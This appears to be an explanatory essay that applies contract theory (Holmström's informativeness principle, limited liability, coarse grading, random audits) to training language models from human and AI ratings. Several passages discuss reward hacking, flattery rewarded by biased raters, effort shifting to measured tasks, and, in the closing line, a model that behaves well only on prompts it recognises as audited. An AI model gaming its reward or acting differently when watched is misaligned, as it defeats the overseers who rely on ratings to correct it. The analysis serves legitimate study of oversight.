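# Holmström's informativeness principle with a limited overseer: whether partial human ratings still improve a learned agent's incentives

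## Hidden effort, performance pay and training from ratings

The informativeness principle is a result in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work the payer cannot fully observe. Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) that any signal carrying extra information about a worker's hidden effort, however noisy, can improve the worker's contract. The employer in his model could use every signal at no cost and knew how each one depended on effort. Developers of language models are in a weaker position, because they train their models partly on grades from people, and from other models standing in for people, and these graders can check only some of what they grade. Whether such grades still improve the model's incentives depends on how performance pay works and on how training turns a grade into a change in behaviour.

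### The hidden-action problem

Contract theorists call the party who wants work done the principal and the party who does it the agent. The agent bears the burden of working, but the principal cannot see what the agent does and can reward only signals related to it. This is called the hidden-action problem, or moral hazard.

Suppose a publisher hires a translator for a manual. The translator can work carefully, which costs him 2 in effort, or carelessly, which costs him nothing. A careful translation satisfies the customer with probability 0.8, a careless one with probability 0.4. A satisfied customer is worth 20 to the publisher and an unsatisfied one nothing, so care raises her expected revenue from 8 to 16, far more than the 2 it costs. But a fixed wage gives the translator no reason to be careful, because he receives the same sum either way and saves 2 by being careless.

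Suppose the publisher adds a bonus for a satisfied customer. Taking care raises the translator's expected pay by 0.4 times the bonus, so a bonus of at least 5 covers the cost of his effort. The publisher still can't see that effort, but the bonus works because effort changes the odds of something the publisher can see.

The cost of the bonus to her depends on the translator. If he is risk-neutral (he cares only about his average pay) and can pay fines, she can pay him 3 for a satisfied customer and charge him 2 for an unsatisfied one. His average pay is then 2, exactly the cost of care, and she keeps 14, as much as if she had watched him work. Economists call this outcome the first best. Hidden effort alone therefore leaves her no worse off. The textbook chapter *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* makes this point before relaxing the two assumptions behind it.

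One of those assumptions is that the publisher can collect fines. Under limited liability, the agent's pay cannot fall below a floor. If that floor is zero, the cheapest contract that secures care pays 5 for success and nothing for failure. Average pay rises to 4, and the publisher's payoff falls from 14 to 12. If the signal were noisier, so that care raised the probability of success only from 0.5 to 0.7, the bonus would have to be 10 and average pay would be 7. The publisher would then do better to pay nothing and accept careless work.

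The other assumption is that the agent does not mind risk. Suppose that on a larger job a satisfied customer is worth 100. A payment of w gives the translator √w units of satisfaction, taking care lowers his satisfaction by 2, and other work would give him 2. If the publisher could see his effort, she could pay a flat wage of 16, since √16 − 2 = 2. Because she cannot, the square roots of the payments for success and failure must differ by 5, and the cheapest pair he will accept is 25 for success and 0 for failure, which averages 20. The extra 4 compensates him for bearing risk that serves only to motivate him. In *Basic Moral Hazard Models*, a set of lecture slides, Jiang (2024) distinguishes this loss from poor risk sharing from the distortion that limited liability causes. In both cases the principal gets only the second best, which is the most she can attain when actions are hidden.

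### The likelihood ratio

How much pay should respond to an observation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one action divided by its probability under another. In the translator's case, the ratio for care over no care is 0.8/0.4 = 2 when the customer is satisfied and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 when the customer is unsatisfied.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the rule for an agent who dislikes risk and chooses between two actions:

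1/u′(s) = λ + μ × (1 − 1/ℓ)

Here s is the pay after an observation, u′(s) is the satisfaction the agent gets from a little more money at that level of pay, and ℓ is the likelihood ratio. The constants λ and μ take whatever values make the agent willing to sign and to work. In the larger translation job they are 8 and 4, and 1/u′(s) is 2√s. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence about effort either way, so the rule sets pay at 16, the flat wage. Pay rises to 25 if the customer is satisfied and falls to 0 if not. Holmström finds it surprising that the optimal contract has the form of a statistical inference about effort, since the principal designed the contract and already knows what the agent will choose.

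The rule is stricter when the agent is risk-neutral and cannot be paid less than zero. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, report that with two actions the best contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. The best contract also pays for only one outcome in their running example, which adds a third option of doing nothing. The outcomes there are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the outcome worth 1, which is more likely under moderate effort than under high effort. They also warn that optimal contracts are sensitive to small errors in the principal's knowledge of the probabilities, which is a serious problem for any overseer who has to guess them.

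### From ratings to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a language model from ratings, also rewards a signal instead of what the signal is meant to measure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, to describe the original method. OpenAI began with a model that could only continue text and tuned it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. It then collected comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and ran the final stage of training on 31,000 prompts.

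In a comparison, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say that he was busy and that professors have to deal with it. The rater prefers the apology, and the record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

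To turn such records into scores, developers assume that each answer has an underlying quality r and that raters perceive it with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores, while a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

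The developer next trains a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.

In the last step the developer trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The aim is to maximise

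average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The developer includes the penalty because the reward model only approximates what the developer wants, and a policy trained too hard to maximize its score can reward hack, which means scoring well without doing what the overseer wanted. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice the developer samples answers, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

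In this solution, a small β acts roughly like a large bonus. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1.

### Who does the rating in 2026

People no longer do most of this rating work alone. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's constitutional AI was the early large-scale example. A model is used to pick which of two answers better fits a written principle, and training continues as before. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. The claim about AI ratings seems safer than the one about human ratings, since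 Lambert also warns in *Lecture 8* of his course that subtle systematic biases pass from preference data straight into the model.

When an answer can be checked automatically, developers often drop the rater and compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) credits these verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in this stage of training. For open-ended tasks, it describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one prompt, as increasingly the default. In an example from Lambert's book, a request for five obscure museum artefacts comes with ten criteria, from "exactly five" to engaging language. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a model judges each criterion and the training system combines the judgements into one number, so the result depends heavily on the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided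 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though their developers only partly document the practice.

Lambert reports that companies still regard human ratings as a major technical advantage, and he expects larger projects that begin with AI feedback to add human feedback later. The overseer of a current model is therefore a mix of people, AI judges and automatic tests.

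### Three limits on an overseer

The mixture can fall short in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The overseer may see only part of the output. For example, a publisher might read only two of a manual's ten chapters. In training, a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem misses errors in the reasoning, and a rubric leaves out whatever its writer did not think of. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies an older result from economics to AI training. The result is that workers with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones their employer can measure.

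The overseer may also see everything but report only a coarse grade, like a publisher who reads all ten chapters and answers only "accept" or "reject". Lambert's lecture shows rating forms with a single thumbs up or down, a five-point scale that includes a tie, and, for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, an eight-point scale without a tie. Almost all developers then reduce the grades to a winner and a loser, so a slight preference and a strong one leave the same record. Combining many ratings recovers some of the lost detail, because raters disagree more often about close pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula estimates the size of a gap from the frequency of disagreement. The mix of qualities behind a single choice, such as honesty, tone and length, is harder to recover.

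The last limit is that the overseer misjudges some kinds of output. Here the publisher reads everything and grades finely, but mistakes fluent prose for accurate prose. This error is systematic because it favours one kind of output, whereas random error averages to zero for each output. Adding raters reduces random error but not a bias they share. Suppose raters' habits add 0.5 to the score of any confident-sounding answer. At β = 0.1, training makes such an answer about 150 times as likely as a plain one that was equally good and, before training, equally common.

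The same bias need not hurt the principal in Holmström's model. She knows how grades depend on effort and sets pay by the likelihood ratio, so if she knows that customers overrate fluency, she can discount their praise. The Bradley-Terry step makes no such correction because it treats every choice as an unbiased but noisy report of quality.

### Matching the terms

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces the idea of reading a reward model as a contract to a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, and treats the language model as the agent. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the organisation that adopts a model as the principal, and monitoring of the model's outputs as one remedy for what the organisation cannot see. The correspondences proposed below are still to be tested, and some already look weak.

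| Contract term | Proposed training term | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Developer, with its raters and tests | Raters have habits and aims of their own |
| Agent | Policy | It signs nothing and has no outside job |
| Hidden action | How the model arrived at its output | Developers can record much of the process but cannot judge all of it |
| Signal | Comparison, rubric score or test result | The reward model extends it to outputs nobody rated |
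| Pay | Reward during training | Reward alters the model; the model does not spend it |
| Bonus rate | Amount of optimisation, such as a small β | The match is loose |
| Cost of effort | Penalty for leaving the starting model | The developer chooses its size |
| Limited liability | None obvious | Adding a constant to every score changes nothing |

The largest unstated assumption is in the row on the agent. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the model as "implicitly" accepting or rejecting its contract, which is a poor description of a system that the developer simply updates. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues more carefully that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, so researchers should measure the response instead of assuming it.

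The literature offers five main answers to whether ratings from a limited overseer still improve a model's incentives. On Holmström's view, every informative rating helps, however noisy. Work on principals with limited attention suggests that a limited overseer can do well, even with coarse grades, by choosing what to check. Other economists find that some informative ratings are not worth using, because collecting or acting on them takes more resources than the benefit justifies. The theory of agents with several tasks predicts that partial ratings can do harm by drawing effort away from whatever nobody rates. Some critics hold that the contract model does not fit learned agents, because training changes a model instead of offering it a deal.

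## The view that every informative evaluation helps

Holmström's proof of the informativeness principle shows how the principal can use even a very noisy signal without doing more harm than good. This result is not obvious, because such a signal adds luck to the agent's pay.

### The principal's problem

The agent chooses an action a, which can be thought of as effort. The outcome is an amount of money x that depends on both effort and luck, so effort determines only its probability density f(x, a). More effort makes high outcomes more likely. The principal pays the agent s(x) and keeps x − s(x), which gives her utility G(x − s(x)). The agent's utility is U(s(x)) − V(a), where V is the burden of effort. Each extra unit of pay raises U by less than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse.

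The principal looks for the payment rule and the level of effort that make the average of G as large as possible, under two constraints. The agent must do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and the effort she wants must be the effort he would choose for himself, given the payments. Following the economist James Mirrlees, Holmström replaces the constraint on the agent's choice with the condition that a slight change in effort would gain the agent nothing:

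∫ U(s(x)) f_a(x, a) dx = V′(a)

Here f_a is the rate at which the density changes as effort rises. The best payment rule then satisfies, at each outcome,

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

The left side is the value of a little more money to the principal divided by its value to the agent. If the agent didn't need to be motivated, efficient risk sharing would keep this ratio at the constant λ for every outcome. The last term moves pay away from efficient risk sharing. The fraction f_a/f is the likelihood ratio for small changes in effort. It is positive for outcomes that extra effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. It also measures how much a change in pay at outcome x motivates the agent relative to how much it disturbs risk sharing, because the first effect is proportional to f_a and the second to f, the frequency with which x occurs.

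The multiplier μ is the value to the principal of a slightly stronger incentive. The rest of the argument depends on Holmström's proof that μ is positive, which means that even under the best contract the principal would like more effort than she gets.

### What counts as new information

Suppose both parties also observe a second signal y. The condition for the best contract keeps its form, with f(x, y, a) in place of f(x, a), so pay should vary with y exactly when f_a/f varies with y. It does not vary when the density splits into two factors:

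f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

Effort appears only in h, and y appears only in g, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for effort. Holmström calls y informative when the density does not split in this way. His Proposition 3 is that a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative, where "valuable" means that a contract using y can make both parties strictly better off.

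In his Nobel lecture, Holmström illustrates the condition with insurance. Suppose a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the size of the resulting loss. A break-in is evidence of carelessness, so the insurer should charge a deductible, but the size of the loss adds no evidence, so the insurer should pay everything above the deductible.

A signal can also be informative because it concerns luck. A salesman's poor year is weaker evidence of low effort if his competitors had a poor year too. The lecture uses this to defend judging people relative to others in the same conditions, even though they don't control what the others do.

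### The proof

If y is uninformative, the principal can improve any contract that makes pay depend on it. At each outcome x, the principal can replace the payments that vary with y with one sure payment that gives the agent the same average satisfaction. The weights in that average come from g, which does not depend on effort, so the change leaves his satisfaction at each level of effort unchanged, and he works as hard as before. But because he is risk-averse, he will accept a smaller sure sum in place of the gamble that y added to his pay, so the principal pays less on average.

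If y is informative, then at some outcomes its possible values fall into two groups, with a higher f_a/f in one group ("good news") than in the other ("bad news"). The principal starts from the best contract that ignores y and adds a small bet: a little more pay after good news and a little less after bad, in amounts that leave average pay at that outcome unchanged. Since pay did not vary with y before, a small enough bet has almost no effect on either party's average satisfaction. Yet effort makes good news likelier, so the agent has a new reason to work. The principal's gain is

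μ × U′(s(x)) × δ × f(x, good news) × (f_a/f after good news − f_a/f after bad news)

where δ is the extra payment after good news. Every factor is positive. Repeating the bet at all such outcomes makes the principal strictly better off, and she can pass part of the gain to the agent. Steven Shavell independently proved this half of the result, that informative signals have value.

### Why noise does not cancel the gain

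The proof does not depend on how noisy y is, because the incentive from a bet grows in proportion to its size, while the loss from its risk grows with the square of its size. Halving the bet halves the incentive but cuts the loss to a quarter, so a small enough bet is always worth making.

In the larger translation job, the publisher pays 25 if the customer is satisfied and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of 20. Suppose she also hires a proofreader who does only slightly better than chance, approving 55% of careful translations and 45% of careless ones, whether or not the customer is satisfied. When the customer is satisfied, she pays the translator a little more if the proofreader approved and a little less if he did not, so that the translator's satisfaction from pay differs by t. She can choose the payments so that a careful translator neither gains nor loses on average. A careless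 one then loses an average of 0.1t whenever the customer is satisfied, because the proofreader approves his work less often.

Care is now more attractive than it needs to be, so the publisher can narrow the gap between what she pays for satisfied and for unsatisfied customers. For a bet of size t, this saves her 0.16t on average, while the extra variation in pay costs her about 0.2t². A bet of 0.04 saves 0.0064 and costs 0.0003. The best bet is 0.4, which saves 0.064 and costs 0.032, and a bet above about 0.8 costs more than it saves.

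So the proofreader is only just worth having, since he takes 0.03 off a wage bill of 20. The publisher can choose the right bet only because she knows the figures of 55% and 45%.

### The machine repairman

Holmström's example is a repairman who maintains a machine. His effort a equals the average time until the machine breaks down, and the machine earns one unit of money per unit of time. Breakdown times x follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of failure in the next moment does not depend on how long the machine has run. Pay of w gives the repairman satisfaction of 2√w, his effort reduces that satisfaction by a², and the principal is risk-neutral.

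For this distribution f_a/f = (x − a)/a², and the condition for the best contract gives

s(x) = (λ + μ(x − a)/a²)²

The repairman chooses effort a only if μ = a³, and the best level of effort solves 4a³ + 2λa = 1. With λ = 1/2, effort is 1/2 and pay is (1/4 + x/2)². He receives 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time, and steeply more if it lasts longer. If the principal could see his effort, she would ask for an effort of 1 and pay a flat 1/4. Total welfare, counting her money in full and his satisfaction at half weight, is 9/16 when effort is hidden and 3/4 when it is visible.

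Holmström then adds a component that the repairman cannot influence, which fails after an average time k. If no one can tell which component caused a breakdown, some of the repairman's pay depends on the added one, and inducing effort a requires μ = a³(1 + a/k)². If the principal can identify the component that failed, μ falls to a³(1 + a/k). The expected wage above what she would pay if she could see effort falls from a⁴(1 + a/k)² to a⁴(1 + a/k). With a and k both equal to 1/2, it halves, from 1/4 to 1/8.

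With λ still at 1/2, the repairman receives 4x² for a breakdown at time x if the cause is unknown. If the principal knows the cause, he receives x² when his own component failed and (x + 1/2)² when the other one did. For a breakdown at time 1/4, these payments are 1/4, 1/16 and 9/16. His average satisfaction at every level of effort is the same under both schemes, so he works equally hard. Knowing the cause lowers the principal's average wage bill from 1/2 to 3/8.

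### Casual, random and conditional checks

Holmström concluded that "even the most casual supervision" can benefit both sides, because a supervisor's impression that is independent of output is informative if its probabilities vary with effort at all. The principal may also check only when the result is bad, or at random. A signal she sees only sometimes is still informative, and she may save more on checking than the lost information is worth. Random checks work best when they are precise. If a check reveals effort exactly and the principal can impose heavy penalties, even a tiny chance of a check is enough.

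Holmström also found that, under a mild technical condition, the principal gains from knowing only whether y fell within a particular range, so even pass-or-fail grades have some value.

Proposition 3 does not give the size of any of these gains. They cannot exceed the value of seeing the agent's effort directly, and Holmström points out that this value can be negligible.

Holmström's result also depends on several conditions. The signal must be free to obtain and build into the contract. The principal must be able to choose any payment rule. If she restricts herself to linear bonuses, for example, an informative signal may not help. The agent must have a single best response to the contract, and it must lie strictly between the least and the most effort he could make. Holmström admitted that this last condition is very hard to verify outside particular examples, and he left the question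 open. He did relax the assumption that the agent knows no more than the principal when choosing his effort. If the agent first learns how difficult the job is, informative signals are still valuable except in coincidental cases.

### Temptations that a signal misses

The condition on slight changes in effort is a shortcut that economists call the first-order approach. It works only if slight changes are all the principal has to worry about. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, give the example of an academic who is tempted to stay at home for the day, not just to leave the office a minute early. They also point out that many choices, such as which strategy to follow or whom to hire, have no natural order, so a "slight change" in them has no meaning.

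Suppose a manager can run a sound project, slack off, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. His hours in the office are evidence about whether he is slacking. But if the pet project is the stronger temptation, tying his pay to those hours doesn't improve his contract, because he would work the same hours on either project. An audit of the project would distinguish the sound choice from both alternatives. Chaigneau and colleagues call a signal globally informative if it changes the likelihood ratio between the action the principal wants and every other action.

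Even a globally informative signal is not always valuable. In one of their examples, two alternatives, A and B, are equally tempting to the agent. Success with a signal of 1 is twice as likely under the desired action as under A, and exactly as likely as under B. Success with a signal of 0 is twice as likely under the desired action as under B, and exactly as likely as under A. Extra pay for a signal of 1 would discourage A but make B more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. This result depends on an exact tie, which a small change in almost any of the numbers would break. The three economists prove that globally informative signals are valuable except on a set of parameters of measure zero, meaning that parameters drawn at random would almost never fall in it.

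The principle still holds after this correction, but the signal must meet a stricter condition. This matters for language models because they can depart from a good answer in many ways, such as by being vague, flattering or false. A rating that detects vagueness but not flattery is informative about the output, but it may not improve the model's incentives if flattery is the departure that raises its reward.

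### Signals that cannot change pay

Holmström's proof also requires that the principal be able to raise and lower pay. In his lecture, Holmström recounts an example by Mirrlees in which output equals effort plus normally distributed noise, so an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort. If there is no limit on punishment, the principal can come as close as she likes to the first best by punishing only the very worst results very severely.

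Limited liability rules out such penalties, and it can also make an informative signal worthless. In *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014) study a risk-neutral agent, who under limited liability is paid only after the observations with the highest likelihood ratio. In their example, high output has a ratio of 8/3 whatever the signal. Low output has a ratio of 1/3 with one value of the signal and 2/3 with the other, so the signal is evidence about effort only when output is low. But the agent already receives nothing for low output, and the principal cannot pay him less. If effort costs 1, she pays 12/5 for high output and ignores the signal.

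In the smaller translation job, the publisher paid 5 for a satisfied customer and nothing otherwise, which cost her 4 on average. The weak proofreader's report is again useful only when the customer is satisfied. If the publisher instead pays about 7.7 only when the customer is satisfied and the proofreader approves, she gives the same incentive at an average cost of about 3.4. With a floor on pay and a risk-neutral agent, she should therefore check only after good results, whereas Holmström's example of a conditional check was to look only after bad ones.

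A limit on what the principal can pay narrows the useful range further. If she can't pay more than the output, the best contract gives the agent the whole output if it exceeds a threshold and nothing otherwise. A signal can then affect the agent's pay only by moving that threshold. Chaigneau and colleagues conclude that middling results are worth investigating, and that it may be reasonable not to investigate whether a catastrophe was bad luck.

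This exception probably has little force in training, where rewards have no obvious floor.

### How much a signal is worth

In 1979 Holmström believed that the only general way to compare signals was the statistician David Blackwell's criterion, under which one signal is better than another if adding noise to it produces the other. This criterion can't rank many pairs of signals, because neither is a noisy version of the other. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, found a criterion that ranks more of them. Under Kim's criterion, the principal does better with the signal whose likelihood ratios are more widely spread around the same average.

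The repairman's case is consistent with this. The average of f_a/f is always zero. When a and k are both 1/2, the ratio's variance is 1 if the principal does not know which part failed and 2 if she does. The extra expected wage in this example is a² divided by that variance, which again gives 1/4 and 1/8. A signal is weak when its likelihood ratios are all close together, so that no observation provides much evidence.

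Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*, extends the idea to agents with many possible actions, without using the first-order approach and with limits on pay. If one signal ranks above another in his ordering, the principal can use it to induce every action the weaker signal could, at no greater cost. When the agent is complicated, the wider choice of actions may matter more to the principal than the saving. According to *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, Kim's criterion can seldom compare two auditing policies; the paper offers a finer criterion that often can.

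Greater precision may also help much less than expected, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014). In their model, the agent receives the amount by which measured performance exceeds a threshold, and nothing below it. Less noise means fewer lucky windfalls, which saves the principal money. It also affects the agent's incentive to work. When the threshold is low, a lazy agent can hope to clear it by luck, so less noise strengthens his incentive. When the threshold is high, even a hard-working agent needs some luck to clear it, so less noise discourages him. The principal must then lower the threshold, which reduces her saving. Thresholds are high when agents are easy to motivate, and in those cases the gain from precision can approach zero.

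### The case for noisy human ratings

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts because developers, like employers, almost unavoidably misspecify what they want. A defender of Holmström's view can accept this, because the principle requires a measure whose probabilities change with what the agent does, even if the measure is not correct. A rater who picks the better of two answers 55% of the time provides such a measure.

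Noise should even be cheaper in training than in employment. In Holmström's model it is costly because the agent dislikes risk. The lecture gives the best bonus rate for a simple contract that pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c″ measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. The best rate stays above zero however large the noise is. If r is zero, the best rate is 1 whatever the noise. A policy trained to maximise average reward acts as if r were zero. The penalty for moving away from the starting model affects which rewards work best, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* builds it into the model's response, but the penalty does not make the policy averse to noisy rewards.

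This argument implies slightly more than it should. With such an agent and no floor on pay, one signal that separates the action the principal wants from the alternatives is enough to secure the first best, so a further signal would have no value to her, however informative. If extra ratings are valuable in training, it must be for other reasons. They reduce the number of samples a developer needs to discover which answers are better, and they separate answers that have the same existing ratings.

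Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, a format that already follows Holmström's logic about luck. Some prompts are harder than others, and a model should not lose reward for getting a hard one. The comparison removes the prompt's difficulty from the rating, much as identifying the broken part removed bad luck from the repairman's pay.

Random mistakes by the rater are also less harmful than they look. Suppose a rater fails a share m of good answers and passes a share n of bad ones. On average, the gap in reward between good and bad answers shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − m − n. In the exact solution to the training problem, the best policy depends on reward divided by β, so a developer who knows J can multiply β by J and get the same policy as with a perfect rater. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result for a training method that scores several answers to a prompt against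 one another: training moves towards correct answers when J is positive, more slowly the smaller J is, and stalls when J = 0.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned from unit tests (automatic checks on code) with errors added to the verdicts. The best average score during training was 0.892 when 5% of good answers failed and 5% of bad ones passed, 0.869 with 30% errors of each kind, and 0.781 with 50% of each, which made the verdict no better than a coin toss. Compared with that baseline, the improvement with 30% errors was about four-fifths of the improvement with 5%. The runs shared a single random seed, and one setting with more false passes scored 0.906, so small differences mean little. The broad pattern still supports the view that a poor grader can be useful.

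Those errors were random by design. Raters who share a bias may judge most answers correctly and still prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth. J would then be positive overall but negative for that kind of answer. Holmström's principal would know about the bias and could reward the answers the raters reject. Training in *Rate or Fate?* treats the grader's verdicts as correct, so a negative J makes the model learn the wrong answers.

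## The view that a limited overseer loses little by grading coarsely and checking selectively

In Holmström's model, the principal can set a different payment for every value of every signal at no cost. A publisher with forty manuals and one editor can't do this, but she can ask him to mark each manual "accept" or "reject", or to read a few closely and ignore the rest. Both options discard information, but several economists have found that she often loses surprisingly little if she chooses carefully which information to give up.

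### Paying for finer grades

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, add the cost of processing information to Holmström's model. Their motivating example is a call centre whose software can turn recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The ratings could be based on the customer's mood, the employee's tone or particular words, but running the software costs money. The manager chooses how to sort conversations into grades and what to pay for each grade, aiming for the lowest total of wages and processing costs that still makes the employee work.

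The agent in this model either works, at a cost of c, or shirks, at no cost. He is risk-averse, and his pay cannot fall below zero. Each output has a value

z = 1 − (its probability if he shirks) / (its probability if he works)

Here z is the term 1 − 1/ℓ from Holmström's rule for two actions. It is positive for outputs that suggest work and negative for outputs that suggest shirking, and it averages zero for an agent who works. The z of a grade is the average z of the outputs that receive that grade.

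Li and Yang prove that the best grades are intervals of z. The top grade takes all outputs above some cut, the next takes those between that cut and a lower one, and so on. Suppose the manager puts some conversations with a low z in a well-paid grade and equally common ones with a higher z in a worse-paid grade. If she swaps them, each grade occurs as often as before, so her processing costs stay the same. But the better pay now goes to conversations that are stronger evidence of work, so the same wages motivate the employee more and the manager can reduce them. Two grades with the same z should merge, because they would earn the same pay. The bottom grade earns nothing.

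If the agent can shirk in several ways, each way has its own z, and the manager should sort outputs by a weighted sum of the z's. The largest weights go to the kinds of shirking that tempt the agent most.

The proof assumes that the effort of processing depends only on how often each grade occurs, so sorting answers by accuracy takes no more effort than sorting them by length. This suits software better than people, because a human rater needs far more effort to judge accuracy than length. The theorem therefore describes the best use of judgements about quality that an overseer is already able to make.

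### Where to put the cut

In Li and Yang's worked example, a wage of w gives the agent √w units of satisfaction, and z is spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2 when he works. If grade n occurs with frequency π_n and has an average z of z_n, the lowest average wage that makes him work is

c² / Σ π_n max(0, z_n)²

With two grades, the best cut is at z = 1/6. A third of a working agent's outputs then receive the top grade, and their average z is 1/3, so the sum is 1/27 and the average wage is 27c². The manager pays 81c² for the top grade and nothing for the other. Shirking lowers the agent's chance of the top grade from a third to two-ninths, so he loses an average of 9c × 1/9 = c in satisfaction, which is what he saves by shirking.

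The same formula gives the cost of other rating scales.

| Rating scale | Lowest average wage |
|---|---|
| Two grades, cut at the median | 32c² |
| Two grades, best cut | 27c² |
| Three equally common grades | 27c² |
| Five equally common grades | 25c² |
| Three grades, best cuts | 25c² |
| Unlimited grades | 24c² |

Moving a single cut from the median to 1/6 saves 5c². Adding unlimited further grades then saves only another 3c². Three equally common grades are no better than two well-placed ones, because the middle grade has a z of zero and earns no pay. With N grades and the best cuts, the wage is (24 + 6/(N(N − 1)))c², so a fourth grade saves only half of c². Holmström had shown that even a pass-or-fail grade has value, and in this example it has most of the value of the full data.

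The best cut is high because the manager cannot fine the agent, so she gains nothing by distinguishing among bad outputs. A cut at −1/6, which picks out the worst third, would cost 54c². If pay can fall as well as rise, and the agent only has to be willing to sign the contract, the median becomes the best single cut. The risk premium is then 16c², compared with 12c² for unlimited grades. This case is closer to training, where rewards have no obvious floor. Comparing two answers from the same model also divides them evenly, as a median cut does, into one winner and one loser.

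Li and Yang prove that when processing becomes cheaper, the best ratings carry more information and average wages fall. They cite surveys in which manufacturers with better access to information technology graded their workers more finely. That fits the theory, but such firms probably differ in other ways too.

They also consider partly random ratings, which require more attention the more the grade reveals about the output. With two grades, the probability of the higher one follows a logistic curve in z, the same S-shape as the Bradley-Terry formula. An overseer who saves attention on close cases could therefore look just like one who makes random mistakes about them.

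When processing is very expensive, the manager should give one verdict on two workers, either as a team or as rivals, instead of grading each separately. In the square-root example, a simple contest between two workers costs 72c² in wages per worker, compared with 27c² when each gets his own pass-or-fail grade, but it needs only one bit of information instead of two. Preference data also saves a bit, since a rater reports one bit about two answers. The contest is expensive here partly because the two workers' luck is unrelated, whereas the luck of two answers to the same prompt is related.

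### A quick look at everything or a close look at a few

Suppose that the publisher's editor can either glance at every translation or read a few thoroughly. His glance correctly tells careful work from careless work with probability p. A careful translation then wins approval with probability p and a careless one with probability 1 − p, so approval has a z of (2p − 1)/p. Li and Yang's formula gives an average wage of

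c² × p / (2p − 1)²

which is 15c² when p = 0.6.

Now suppose that he audits a random fraction q of the translations and that each audit reveals exactly how careful the translator was. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) attributes this model of inspection, which reveals either the exact action or nothing, to earlier work by Barbos. A translation that passes an audit has a z of 1, and an unaudited one has a z of 0. The average wage is therefore c²/q.

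At p = 0.6, audits require a lower wage than glances once they cover more than one translation in fifteen. If an audit takes ten times as long as a glance, the overseer can audit a tenth of the translations in the time it takes to glance at them all, and the wage falls from 15c² to 10c². This advantage shrinks quickly as the glance improves, as the middle column of the table shows.

| Accuracy of the quick check | Wage with quick checks | Audit rate that matches it | Rate needed if audits can only remove pay |
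|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55c² | 2% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 15c² | 7% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 4.4c² | 23% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 2.2c² | 45% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 1.4c² | 71% | 84% |

This comparison assumes the translator cannot predict which translations the editor will audit. If he could, he would take care over those and neglect the rest. A model that recognised audited prompts could do the same.

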